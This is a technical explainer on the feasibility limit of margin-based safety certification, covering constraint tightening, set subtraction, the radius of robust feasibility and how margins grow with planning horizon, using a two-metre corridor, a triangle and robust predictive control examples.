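# When safety margins leave no certifiable action: the feasibility limit of margin-based certification

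## How a margin makes a model-based safety claim hold in the real world

Model-based safety certification means proving, in a mathematical model of a machine and its surroundings, that the machine will stay within certain limits. Control engineers use it for robots, vehicles and chemical plants, and some AI researchers want to use it for advanced AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, which describes how an AI system affects the outside world, with a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces the certificate, a proof that people can audit.

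A safety proof based on a world model holds only for that model. No model is exact, so a machine can be safe in the model and still hit a real wall. The usual remedy is to require extra clearance in the model, called a margin, beyond what the machine needs in reality. A less accurate model needs a larger margin, and if the model is inaccurate enough, no action leaves enough clearance to pass the safety test.

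### A corridor two metres wide

Suppose an automated vehicle drives along a corridor 2 m wide. For simplicity, we treat the vehicle as a point and measure its position from the left wall. It may touch the walls but not go through them. Before each steering command, a computer predicts the vehicle's resulting position, with an error of up to 0.3 m in either direction.

The predicted centre has to stay between 0.3 m and 1.7 m, a band 1.4 m wide. If the prediction were 0.2 m, the real position could be −0.1 m, which is inside the wall. A prediction of 0.3 m is just far enough from the wall, and the same reasoning gives the limit of 1.7 m on the right.

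If the prediction can be wrong by up to 1.1 m, the predicted centre must be at least 1.1 m from each wall. Staying that far from the right wall puts it at most 0.9 m from the left wall, so no position meets both requirements. Even a prediction on the centre line allows real positions from −0.1 m to 2.1 m, which extend past both walls. Only the prediction has got worse, since the corridor is as wide as before and the vehicle may drive just as well.

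The corridor is enough to fix the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The mathematical description of a system and its surroundings on which engineers check a safety claim | The formula that turns a steering command into a predicted position |
| Model mismatch | The difference between what the model predicts and what the real system does | At most 0.3 m, or at most 1.1 m |
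| Safe set | The states, or pairs of state and action, that the specification allows | Positions from 0 to 2 m |
| Margin | The amount by which engineers shrink the safe set so that a claim about the model also holds for the real system | 0.3 m, or 1.1 m, off each side |
| Tightened set | What remains of the safe set after the margin is gone | 0.3 m to 1.7 m, or nothing |
| Certificate | A checkable proof that an action or a controller meets the specification | The proof that a predicted position lies in the band |
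| Certifiable action | An action that the method can prove safe for every error within the stated bound | A steering command whose predicted position lies in the band |
| Feasibility limit | The largest model error for which the method can still certify at least one action | 1.0 m, where only the centre line is left |

If the tightened set is empty, there is no certifiable action. There may also be none when the set is not empty, because a vehicle can move only a limited distance in one step. If it is 0.1 m from the left wall and can move sideways by at most 0.1 m before the next check, no command brings its predicted position to 0.3 m from the wall. It then has no certifiable action, even though the band is 1.4 m wide. The limit of 1.0 m therefore assumes that the vehicle can reach the centre line.

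*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test for a controller that sets a single number, the input, under both kinds of restriction. The test finds the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound that the motor's limits and the safety conditions place on the input. An input that is safe for every allowed error exists only if the largest lower bound does not exceed the smallest upper bound. In the corridor with the 1.1 m error, the lower bound is 1.1 and the upper bound is 0.9, so no such input exists.

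Real roads have a close counterpart. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019) worked out at Ford how accurately a self-driving car must measure its position. They compare the "protection level", the car's running estimate of its largest possible position error, with the "alert limit", the largest error for which the road leaves room. Because the car's width takes up much of the lane, the sideways alert limit is only 0.57 m on freeways and 0.29 m on local streets. When the protection level is above the alert limit, nobody can guarantee that the car is in its lane, and Reid and colleagues count the positioning service as unavailable.

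The corridor's 0.3 m error would therefore pass on a freeway but exceed the local-street limit by one centimetre. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a later analysis for partly automated cars, gives limits of 0.72 m for freeways and 0.33 m for local streets. The same error would pass under both of these limits, so whether an error is too large depends on the specification as much as on the model.

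### Why the claim carries over to the real system

Soundness follows from the definition of the tightened set, which contains only predicted states that remain in the safe set after adding any error within the bound. The real state is the predicted state plus the error. So if the prediction lies in the tightened set and the error is within its bound, the real state lies in the safe set.

*Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues, 2022) applies this to predictive control, in which a controller plans some steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The method splits each future state into a prediction and an error. It calculates beforehand the most that errors could add to each constrained quantity and subtracts that amount from its limit. In the corridor example, "position at most 2 m" becomes "position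 at most 1.7 m". The amount can differ between constraints and between steps, since errors accumulate over time.

This approach is attractive mostly for practical reasons. The worst-case analysis happens once, before the machine runs. The controller then plans with the error-free model, which takes about as much computation as ignoring errors altogether. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies the approach to a two-wheeled balancing robot. An unknown disturbance of up to 0.075 volts acts on the robot's input, and the controller allows for it by planning a path as if there were no disturbance, but within tightened limits.

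Even a crude model gives a valid certificate if its error bound is correct, but a bound that is slightly too small invalidates the certificate however good the model is. The proofs assume that the bound is correct. For example, *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues, 2022) represents the real system as an estimated model plus unknown errors in the model's coefficients and an unknown outside disturbance. Its proof assumes known sets that contain these errors and the disturbance.

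The bound must also cover errors other than bad forecasts. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors in observation, memory and carrying out an action also affect decisions. For the vehicle, the 0.3 m must therefore include the error in its estimated current position and any difference between the commanded and actual steering.

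A bound can be wrong in either direction. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), errors in a learned world model make a safety filter, a program that overrides unsafe commands, either overly conservative or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe regions. Reid and colleagues use a separate term, integrity, for how often the true position error exceeds the protection level. They want such failures to be about as rare as in aviation and rail, where the limit is around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of operation.

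### Empty sets and vacuous certificates

A large model error can make certification useless in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can leave the tightened set empty, as in the 1.1 m corridor, so the method cannot certify any action. It can also make the certificate vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out, such as a bound of 1 on the probability of an accident.

A certificate for the corridor can also be vacuous. Suppose the vehicle drives down the centre line and the certificate states that its real position will be within 1.1 m of the prediction. This is true, but the permitted range covers the full width of the corridor and extends slightly into both walls, so anyone who already knew that the vehicle was in the corridor learns nothing from it.

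Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formula that can go the same way. They give it in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately: the uncertainty of the model can enter the calculation, they answer, and the guarantee will then be as strong as the model is reliable. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof on that model covers n steps. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

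(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 1%, the guaranteed probability of good behavior is about 90% over ten steps and about 0.004% over a thousand. The lower figure is still a valid bound, but nearly any system would meet it. The reply is right that the guarantee depends on how reliable the model is, but that doesn't ensure the guarantee is useful.

An empty set is hard to miss in practice, because a predictive controller with strict constraints then returns no command and something else has to take over. A vacuous certificate is probably worse to have in a safety file, because it looks like any other certificate until somebody reads the number in it.

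An action can be safe even when the set of certifiable actions is empty. Bujarbaruah and colleagues explain that tightening ensures a quantity a stays below a limit b by finding some c that is at least as large as a and requiring c to stay below b. This condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For the vehicle with a predicted position of 1.0 m and an error bound of 1.1 m, the worst case c is 2.1 m, which is past the right wall at 2 m, so the test fails. But the actual error might be 5 cm, in which case the vehicle is safe near the middle of the corridor.

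An empty set does not show that a safe action exists, either. If oil on the floor made the vehicle slide into a wall whatever the command, the calculation with 1.1 m would come out the same. An empty set establishes only that this method, with this model and this bound, cannot certify any action.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of demanding safety against every error in a set comes from robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, replaced the usual list of inequalities that a solution must satisfy with a condition that whole sets must fit inside another set. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) dates the field's main development to the preceding fifteen years. In the basic approach it describes, the user specifies a set of values that the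 uncertain data might take, without probabilities, and the constraints must hold for every value in the set.

A long-standing worry is that robust decisions are too conservative. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) notes that a very large uncertainty set yields decisions that are robust but sometimes too conservative to be useful in practice. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) says that robust solutions need not be overly conservative and in many cases are very similar to those from methods that use probabilities. Both can be right, because how conservative a solution is depends heavily on the size of the uncertainty set.

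The method entered predictive control because constraints and disturbances together can leave a controller with a problem that has no solution. To address this, Chisci and colleagues (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, tightened the constraints in advance by suitably chosen amounts.

Industrial engineers tighten constraints because the model is a simplification, its limits may not match the plant's real limits, disturbances occur, and measurements of the plant's state are inexact. Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, show the benefits and drawbacks of tightening. They ran a predictive controller on a Siemens S7-1500, a common factory control computer, and connected it to a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor is nonlinear, while the controller's model is a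 linear approximation around one operating point, so the two differ considerably.

The reactor had to stay at or below 117 °C, keep the concentration of its product at 0.72 mol/l or more, and make at least 155 mol of it per hour. Without margins, 96.9% of 1,156 test runs had no violation. Gracia and colleagues then set margins of 1.5 °C, 0.08 mol/l and 20 mol per hour, so the controller aimed for at most 115.5 °C, at least 0.80 mol/l and at least 175 mol per hour. The share of runs without a violation rose to 99.5%. With a temperature margin of 3 °C, it was 99.8%.

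Tightening the limit meant the plant could no longer settle at some operating points an operator might ask for. For example, a concentration of 0.75 mol/l satisfies the real limit but not the tightened one. Gracia and colleagues accepted this because they considered constraint satisfaction crucial.

Gracia and colleagues chose these margins by trial rather than deriving them from a proven bound on the error, partly because worst-case bounds can make a controller too cautious. The one-line argument above therefore does not cover them. Their guarantee is instead statistical. With very high confidence, a new run has at least a 97% chance of keeping its violations below a small threshold.

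In the reactor, the margins removed part of the operating range, and larger ones would have removed more. Work that does rely on a proven bound often assumes that the margins never remove the whole range. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) requires the tightened sets to have some interior left, and otherwise prescribes a smaller error bound or a shorter interval between control updates. This is sensible advice for an engineer who can build a better model, but writing down a smaller bound without a better model only makes the certificate false. An engineer who can't improve the model needs to know how large its error can be before nothing is left to certify.

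## When subtracting the margin leaves nothing

If the machine's dynamics and motors let it reach every position in the safe set, at least one action is certifiable exactly when the set of possible errors fits somewhere inside the safe set.

To see why, call the safe set S and the set of errors within the bound E. With z for a prediction, the tightened set is

S ⊖ E = { z : z + e lies in S for every e in E }.

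This operation is set subtraction, also called the Pontryagin difference, the Minkowski difference or the erosion of S by E (*Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, 2020). Adding z to every error in E shifts the set by z without changing its shape. So z belongs to the tightened set exactly when E, shifted by z, lies inside S. If no shift of E fits inside S, the tightened set is empty.

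In the corridor, the 0.3 m error makes E an interval 0.6 m long, which fits between the walls, but the 1.1 m error makes it 2.2 m long, which is too long to fit.

Where E is centred doesn't affect whether it fits. Suppose the vehicle slips only to the right, by 0 to 1.8 m. The largest error is far above the earlier limit of 1.0 m, but E is 1.8 m long and still fits, so every prediction between 0 and 0.2 m is certifiable. An engineer who records only "at most 1.8 m" has to allow for slips in both directions, which makes E 3.6 m long and leaves no certifiable prediction.

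### Round errors and the largest ball

In two or three dimensions, an error bound is often a single distance r, and the real position is within r of the prediction. E is then a disc or ball of radius r, and the feasibility limit is the radius of the largest one that fits inside the safe set.

This radius can be small even when the safe set is large. A hall 2 m wide has a limit of 1 m whether it is 10 m or 100 m long. In the shorter hall, the tightened set measures 10 − 2r by 2 − 2r metres with an error of r metres. Its area is 20 m² with no error, 9 m² with an error of 0.5 m and 1.64 m² with an error of 0.9 m. An error of 1 m leaves only a line 8 m long down the middle, and any larger error leaves nothing.

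### Safe sets with straight sides

Engineers often describe a safe set by linear inequalities of the form h·x ≤ k, where h is a list of weights, x is the state and k is the limit. Subtraction is then simple, because it works on one inequality at a time. The real state z + e satisfies the inequality for every error e exactly when

h·z ≤ k − (the largest value of h·e over all errors e in E).

The quantity in brackets is the support function of E, which measures how far E extends in the direction h. Each limit falls by the value of the support function for its own weights. *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (2019) uses this rule and calculates each reduction with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Two common error sets have a formula for the reduction. If E is a ball of radius r, the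 reduction is r times the length of h. If E is a box, in which each coordinate can be wrong by up to r separately, the reduction is r times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

One more linear program tests whether anything is left. Write σᵢ for the reduction of the i-th limit, and find the largest number α for which some x satisfies

hᵢ·x + α σᵢ ≤ kᵢ for every i.

This α is the largest factor by which the error set can be scaled and still fit. A certifiable prediction exists if α is at least 1. If α is 0.8, the engineer must reduce the errors by a fifth before one exists. When E is a ball of radius 1, α is the radius of the largest ball that fits. Linear programming also works for large problems. Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2025) argue in *Polyhedral control design* that these methods can handle sets with thousands or even millions of flat faces.

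### A triangle whose three sides conflict

Suppose a robot has to stay inside a right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 m. Its position (x, y) must satisfy

x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and 4x + 3y ≤ 12.

With a round error of up to r, the first two limits move inward by r. The weights 4 and 3 form a vector of length 5, so the third limit falls by 5r. The tightened constraints are

x ≥ r, y ≥ r and 4x + 3y ≤ 12 − 5r.

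For r = 1.1, the constraints become x ≥ 1.1, y ≥ 1.1 and 4x + 3y ≤ 6.5. Any two of these can be met together. The point (2, 2) satisfies the first and second, (1.1, 0.7) satisfies the first and third, and (0.8, 1.1) satisfies the second and third. But the first two together force 4x + 3y to be at least 7.7, so no point satisfies all three. The linear program gives a limit of r = 1, where only (1, 1) satisfies all three constraints.

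Checking the constraints in pairs would have missed this conflict. Pairs are enough in the corridor and in the earlier test for single-input controllers because both have only one coordinate, so we can just compare the largest lower bound with the smallest upper bound. Helly's theorem gives the general rule for convex sets, which are sets that contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. If a finite collection of convex sets in n dimensions has no point in common, then some n + 1 or fewer of them already have no point in common. For a machine with ten coordinates, eleven constraints can conflict even when any ten of them are compatible.

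A short proof also shows that nothing is left. Adding four times x ≥ 1.1 to three times y ≥ 1.1 gives 4x + 3y ≥ 7.7, which contradicts the third constraint. By Gale's theorem, which Houska and colleagues review, such a proof exists whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution. Some non-negative multipliers then combine the inequalities into the statement that zero is at most a negative number. (This is the condition for an empty set, although their survey prints it as the condition for a non-empty one.) The multipliers help an engineer identify constraints that conflict. If a constraint's multiplier is zero, the proof does not use it, so relaxing that constraint alone would still leave no solution.

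The feasibility limit also depends on how precisely the engineer knows the shape of the errors. If x and y can each be wrong by up to r at the same time, E is a square, and the third limit falls by 7r instead of 5r. The feasibility limit then drops from 1 m to 12/14, or about 0.86 m. With r = 0.9 m, the robot has certifiable positions if r bounds the total distance, but none if r bounds each coordinate separately.

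This calculation is exact for linear inequalities, but some methods for high-dimensional systems store sets in other forms, for which exact subtraction is harder. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024) therefore calculates an inner approximation, a set that lies inside the exact tightened set. Every point in it is certifiable, so the proof remains sound, but the approximation can be empty even when the exact set is not.

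### When the constraints are uncertain too

So far the safe set has been known exactly, and the error has affected only the prediction. In practice the numbers in the constraints, such as the load a floor can bear, are often estimates too. Researchers in robust optimisation use the radius of robust feasibility to measure how much such error a problem can tolerate. The radius is the largest r for which at least one decision satisfies every constraint, whatever the errors of up to r in each constraint's estimated coefficients.

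*Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* (Goberna, Jeyakumar and Li, 2020) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The constraints are 2x ≤ 0 and −x − 3 ≤ 0, so x lies between −3 and 0. Each has the form ax + b ≤ 0, with coefficient pairs (a, b) = (2, 0) and (−1, −3). Each pair can be wrong by any distance up to r.

By the rule for balls, the worst error in a pair adds r times the length of the vector (x, 1) to the left-hand side. The robust constraints are therefore

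2x + r√(x² + 1) ≤ 0 and −x − 3 + r√(x² + 1) ≤ 0.

| r | First constraint | Second constraint, for negative x | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x ≤ 0 | x ≥ −3 | −3 to 0 |
| 0.5 | x ≤ −0.26 | x ≥ −1.92 | −1.92 to −0.26 |
| 1 | x ≤ −0.58 | x ≥ −1.33 | −1.33 to −0.58 |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | x ≤ −1 | x ≥ −1 | Only −1 |
| 1.5 | x ≤ −1.13 | x ≥ −0.94 | Nothing |

Substitution confirms the row for √2. At x = −1, the square root of x² + 1 is also √2, so the error term is √2 × √2 = 2. The constraints become −2 + 2 ≤ 0 and 1 − 3 + 2 ≤ 0, and both hold with equality. No other x satisfies both constraints. Squaring the first gives x² ≥ 1, which for negative x means x ≤ −1, and squaring the second gives (x + 1)(x − 7) ≤ 0, which requires x ≥ −1.

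A particular error shows why the limit is √2. It subtracts 1 from the first number in each pair and adds 1 to the second, a change of length √2. The constraints become x + 1 ≤ 0 and −2x − 2 ≤ 0, and only x = −1 satisfies both. If the error adds slightly more than 1 to the second number in each pair, no x satisfies both constraints.

This is an instance of a general result. In *Robust Solutions to Multi-Objective Linear Programs with Uncertain Data*, Goberna, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2013) proved that for linear constraints with errors of this kind, the radius equals the distance from the estimated constraints to the nearest constraints that have no solution. Solving a convex quadratic program, another standard type of optimisation problem, gives this distance. In the 1990s, James Renegar studied a related notion for linear programs, the distance to infeasibility, which is the smallest change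 to a program's data that leaves it without a solution.

The result assumes that each constraint has separate errors. In the corridor, a single position error affects the distance to both walls, so the errors in the two constraints aren't independent. Whatever the position error is, some prediction would have been safe. The tightened set is empty at 1.1 m because the vehicle has to choose a command before anyone knows the error.

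The radius depends on how the constraints are written as well as on the safe set. The constraints 2x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0 allow the same values of x, but an error of a given size matters more to a coefficient of 1 than to a coefficient of 2. Replacing 2x ≤ 0 with x ≤ 0 in the example lowers the radius from 1.41 to 3/√13, or about 0.83, and moves the last surviving point from −1 to −1.5. The radius is meaningful only if r describes the errors that actually occur in those coefficients. For constraints with different amounts of uncertainty, Goberna, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2022), in *The radius of robust feasibility of uncertain mathematical programs*, give each constraint its own error scale.

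Their survey also has an example of how the best achievable result worsens near the limit. The aim is to minimise x² subject to −x ≤ 0 and x − 2 ≤ 0, which also describe the two-metre corridor. If each coefficient can be wrong by up to α, the values of x that remain run from α/(1 − α) to (2 − α)/(1 + α), and they shrink to the single point x = 1 at α = 0.5. The minimum of x² is 0 without errors, 0.25 at α = 0.33, 0.5 at α = 0.41, 0.75 at α = 0.46 and 1 at the limit. Three-quarters of the increase therefore comes in the last third of the range of α.

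A decision can also become impractical well before the limit. For the constraints x + 1 ≤ 0 and x + 2 ≤ 0, Goberna and colleagues show that solutions exist for every r below 1 but not for r = 1. As r approaches 1, the solutions tend to minus infinity. With r = 0.9, x has to be about −20 or lower, and with r = 0.99, about −200 or lower, so a real motor would reach its own limits before r reached 1.

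An engineer can also set a limit on the cost and maximize the error covered within it. Berthold, Heller and Seidel (2022), in *The Concept of Inverse Robustness*, take the best cost for the estimated data, allow it to rise by a set amount, and look for the decision that covers the largest set of errors. If the problem has a solution when the estimates are treated as exact, this version has one too, because covering no errors is always an option. But the set it covers may leave out some of the errors the machine will meet.

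Most of the work on the radius is theoretical, but *A Radius of Robust Feasibility Approach to Directional Sensors in Uncertain Terrain* (Datta and Nahak, 2025) applies it to networks of cameras and similar sensors that each cover only part of their surroundings. In its model, the radius is the largest error in a sensor's location that still leaves the coverage requirement feasible.

### Narrow passages disappear first

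The corridor, the hall and the triangle are convex, and subtracting a margin from a convex set always leaves a single piece. Floor plans with walls and obstacles are rarely convex, and subtracting a margin can split them into separate pieces. A machine can therefore lose its route to the goal long before the tightened set is empty.

Suppose two square rooms, each 4 m by 4 m, share a thin wall with a doorway 1 m wide, and a robot has to go from one room to the other. If the error bound is the same in every direction, each room has certifiable positions for errors of up to 2 m, but the doorway has them only up to 0.5 m. At 0.6 m the tightened set consists of two pieces, one in each room. The robot can still move within its room, so its controller keeps finding certifiable actions and shows no sign of failure, but no certifiable path leads to the other room. Testing only whether the tightened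 set is empty would put the limit at 2 m, four times the error at which the task becomes impossible.

For a robot with a destination, the limit is the largest error for which the start and the goal lie in the same piece of the tightened set. A route can be certified for errors up to the clearance at its tightest point, and the limit for the trip is the largest such clearance among all routes. If a second, longer route also connects the rooms and is 1.6 m wide throughout, the limit rises from 0.5 m to 0.8 m. For errors between those two values, the robot can certify only the longer route.

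A method that checks positions only at intervals can miss the split. If a robot moves 1 m between checks, with an error of up to 0.6 m, one predicted position can be half a metre before the doorway and the next half a metre beyond it, with both in the tightened set. Unless the method also checks the motion between the two positions, the certificate does not cover the doorway or rule out a collision with its frame.

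Nonconvex sets are also harder to test for emptiness. *Sublevel Set Approximation in The Hausdorff and Volume Metric* (2023) gives a formula for the tightened set that does not depend on convexity. If the safe set is the points where a function g is negative, and V(x) is the largest value g can take when an allowed error is added to x, then the tightened set is the points where V is negative. It is empty if V is never negative. Proving this requires finding the x that minimizes V, and the worst error at each x, but without convexity an algorithm may stop at a local optimum.

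One way around this is to cut the safe set into convex pieces and run the linear program on each. The answer is sound but can be too pessimistic, because the program treats every cut as a boundary of the safe set. Dividing the corridor lengthwise into two strips 1 m wide leaves neither strip with room for an error of 0.6 m on each side, although the undivided corridor still has a certifiable band 0.8 m wide.

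Decisions that allow only whole numbers, such as how many pumps to run, are an extreme case of nonconvexity, because the allowed values are isolated points. *Radius of Robust Feasibility for Mixed-Integer Problems* (Liers, Schewe and Thürauf) extends the radius to problems that mix whole-number and continuous decisions. Requiring some decisions to be whole numbers can't increase the radius, because it only removes options. In the example with x ≤ 0 in place of 2x ≤ 0, the last feasible point was −1.5. If x has to be a whole number, the best remaining choice is −1, and the limit falls from 0.83 to about 0.71.

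## How the margin grows with the horizon and with repeated certification

A controller that checks only its next step can steer a machine into a position where it has no certifiable action. In the corridor with a 0.3 m error, a command can pass the test and still leave the vehicle 0.1 m from the wall, which may be such a position, as in the earlier example. Predictive controllers avoid these positions by checking a sequence of steps, whose length is called the horizon, before they take the first one. Errors accumulate along the sequence, so later steps usually need larger margins, and beyond a certain horizon the margins may leave nothing of the safe set.

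### How one-step errors accumulate

Let e(k) be the largest possible distance between the predicted and real states after k steps, and let w be the largest error the model can make in one step. Let L be the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two states that receive the same command.

After k steps, the prediction and the real state can be e(k) apart, and the model's next step can stretch this distance to L·e(k). Even if the model started from the real state, it could miss the next one by w. So

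e(k + 1) ≤ L·e(k) + w.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) derives this inequality for learned world models and concludes that one-step accuracy controls plan quality only indirectly.

If the controller knows the starting state exactly, e(0) is zero. The bound is then w after one step, Lw + w after two and L²w + Lw + w after three. Summing the series gives

e(k) ≤ w(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1),

or kw if L is exactly 1.

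In the corridor, L depends on the shape of the floor. On a flat floor, an error in the vehicle's position neither grows nor shrinks, so L is 1. If the floor is highest along the centre line, an off-centre vehicle rolls further out, and if the floor is lowest there, the vehicle rolls back. Suppose these slopes multiply the distance from the centre line by 1.2 and 0.8 per step, respectively, and the model's one-step error is up to 1 cm. The margins are then as follows.

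| Steps ahead | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 5 | 3.4 cm | 5 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 10 | 4.5 cm | 10 cm | 26 cm |
| 20 | 4.9 cm | 20 cm | 187 cm |
| 100 | 5.0 cm | 100 cm | About 4,100 km |

When L is below 1, each step removes part of the old error and adds at most w, so the margin levels off at w/(1 − L), here 5 cm. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) proves the bound by induction and calls this leveling off saturation. When L is above 1, the margin soon grows by nearly a factor of L at every step. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds the same three patterns in models that predict a compressed description of the world.

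Errors usually grow (L above 1) in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot handles objects by touch, according to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026).

For a certificate, w must be the worst-case error over every state and command the planner might consider. An average error is not enough, because a planner searches for commands that look good in the model, and some look good only because the model is wrong there. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation and warns that it gets worse the more an agent plans inside a flawed model.

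L is also a worst case, and a single number can badly misrepresent the dynamics. Suppose the error has two coordinates, a and b, and each step turns them into 0.5a + b and 0.5b. The largest stretch in one step is 1.207, so the formula predicts that the error grows without bound. But b halves at every step, and once it is small, a shrinks too. Tracking both coordinates shows that the total error never exceeds about 5.3w, however many steps there are. *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that margins based on Lipschitz constants tend to be conservative.

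### The longest certifiable horizon

Suppose the safe set extends a distance r to either side of the planned path. A plan of k steps then leaves room for the margin as long as w(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1) is at most r. For L above 1, solving for k gives

k ≤ log(1 + (L − 1)r/w) / log L,

rounded down to a whole number. The next table gives the result for r = 1, which in the corridor is the 1 m from the centre line to a wall.

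| L | w = 0.01 | w = 0.005 | w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
| 1.1 | 25 steps | 31 steps | 48 steps |
| 1.2 | 16 steps | 20 steps | 29 steps |
| 1.5 | 9 steps | 11 steps | 15 steps |

On the flat floor, reducing the one-step error w to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. With L = 1.2, the same improvement only extends the horizon from 16 steps to 29. Each extra step multiplies the accumulated error by about 1.2, so w has to shrink by about a sixth to allow one more step, and halving w adds only about four. A horizon of 100 steps would require a one-step error of 2.4 nanometres, compared with 1 cm on the flat floor.

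Widening the corridor by some factor has the same effect as reducing the model error by that factor, because only the ratio r/w enters the formula. Shorter steps don't help by themselves, because splitting each step in two doubles the number of steps in the horizon without extending the time it covers. Lowering L helps more. With w = 0.01, lowering L from 1.2 to 1.1 adds nine steps, while halving the model error adds four.

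The margin can also look harmless for a long time before it takes over. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) estimates L at 1.20143 for its example system, almost the value used here. To allow for errors, the controller shrinks the safe set at step i to a fraction

1 − 0.000174 × (1.20143ⁱ − 1)

of its original size. Over the short horizon in that example the loss is negligible, and on a fine grid of starting states nearly all those with a feasible plan keep one. If we continue the formula, the margin takes 0.1% of the set at step 10, 0.7% at step 20, 4% at step 30, 27% at step 40 and 97% at step 47. At step 48 nothing remains. A test at step 20 would have given little warning of this.

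The margin can become large even when errors grow slowly. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) replaces a predictive controller with a neural network that imitates it, and treats the network's error as a disturbance. Its margin follows the formula above, and the paper notes that the margin's growth can in extreme cases affect feasibility. When L is 1.05, the formula makes the margin after 30 steps about 66 times the one-step error, compared with 30 times when L is 1.

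The proof in *Robust contraction-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems* (Polver, Limon and colleagues, 2025) requires the tightened set at the last step to be non-empty. In a case study with three state variables, the set becomes empty when the horizon exceeds 10 steps. The horizon can't be very short either, because the controller has to look far enough ahead to bring the system closer to its target. Polver and colleagues therefore look for the shortest horizon that still guarantees stability.

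Another option is to plan far ahead but tighten the constraints only over the first part of the plan. *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems* describes an earlier proposal that does this by certifying a short control horizon inside a longer prediction horizon. The later steps can then help the controller choose a good direction without needing ever larger margins.

A model could also predict the state at step k directly, without passing through the steps in between. *Beyond Myopic World Models* points out that the amplification comes from feeding predictions back into the model, so direct prediction gives a tighter bound whenever its error grows more slowly than w(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1). For w = 0.01, L = 1.2 and 16 steps, the step-by-step bound is 0.87, so a direct model with a proven error of 0.3 would cut the bound by about two thirds. That proof would still have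 to cover outside disturbances, because a gust of wind at the first step passes through the real dynamics at every later step, whatever the form of the model.

### Tubes and the levelling off of the margin

The calculations so far assume that the controller fixes all its commands in advance. In practice, it measures the state after every step and can correct deviations, and a certificate can account for these corrections.

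The usual method is to plan a path with the error-free model and add a feedback rule that steers the machine back towards it. Control engineers call the region of possible deviations around the path a tube, and the margin only has to cover this tube. Suppose the vehicle is on the floor that multiplies deviations by 1.2, and it steers back by 0.4 times its current deviation at each step. The combined factor is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so with w = 1 cm the tube never extends more than 5 cm on either side of the path. Feedback therefore removes the limit on the horizon, which was 16 steps without it.

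With feedback, the margin fits at every horizon if w/(1 − L) is at most r, where L now stands for the combined factor. The model's one-step error can therefore be as large as (1 − L)r, or 20 cm in the example. But the vehicle must hold back some of its steering for corrections.

Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation*, use a tube for the two-wheeled balancing robot mentioned earlier, which is unstable without feedback. They chose a contraction factor of 0.815 per step, and their margin δ follows the recursion

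δ(i + 1) = 0.815·δ(i) + δ(1), with δ(0) = 0.

The margin is 3.5 times its one-step value after five steps, 4.7 times after ten and 5.3 times at the end of the 20-step horizon. It levels off at 1/(1 − 0.815), or about 5.4 times the one-step value, so extending the horizon to 200 steps would add less than 2%.

The level at which the margin stops growing depends heavily on how close the factor is to 1. Alongside the recursion, Fici and colleagues print a matrix condition under which the square of the deviation is multiplied by 0.815 at each step. The deviation is then multiplied by the square root of that, about 0.90, so the margin would level off at 10.3 times the one-step value. If they used the condition as printed, the recursion's margin is too small.

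A tube whose width levels off can still be too wide to fit inside the safe set. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* suggests enlarging the region of states that the analysis covers, in addition to the smaller error bound or shorter interval between control updates mentioned earlier. Enlarging the region helps only if it was an assumption of the analysis and not a physical limit.

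In the study's example, a better model would make almost no difference. The controller uses two inputs to make one simulated chaotic system follow another. The tube takes up 152 of the 500 units available for the first input and 98 of the 500 for the second. The learned model's error accounts for less than 1.4% of the disturbance bound on the first input, and the rest covers an outside disturbance and its changes between updates.

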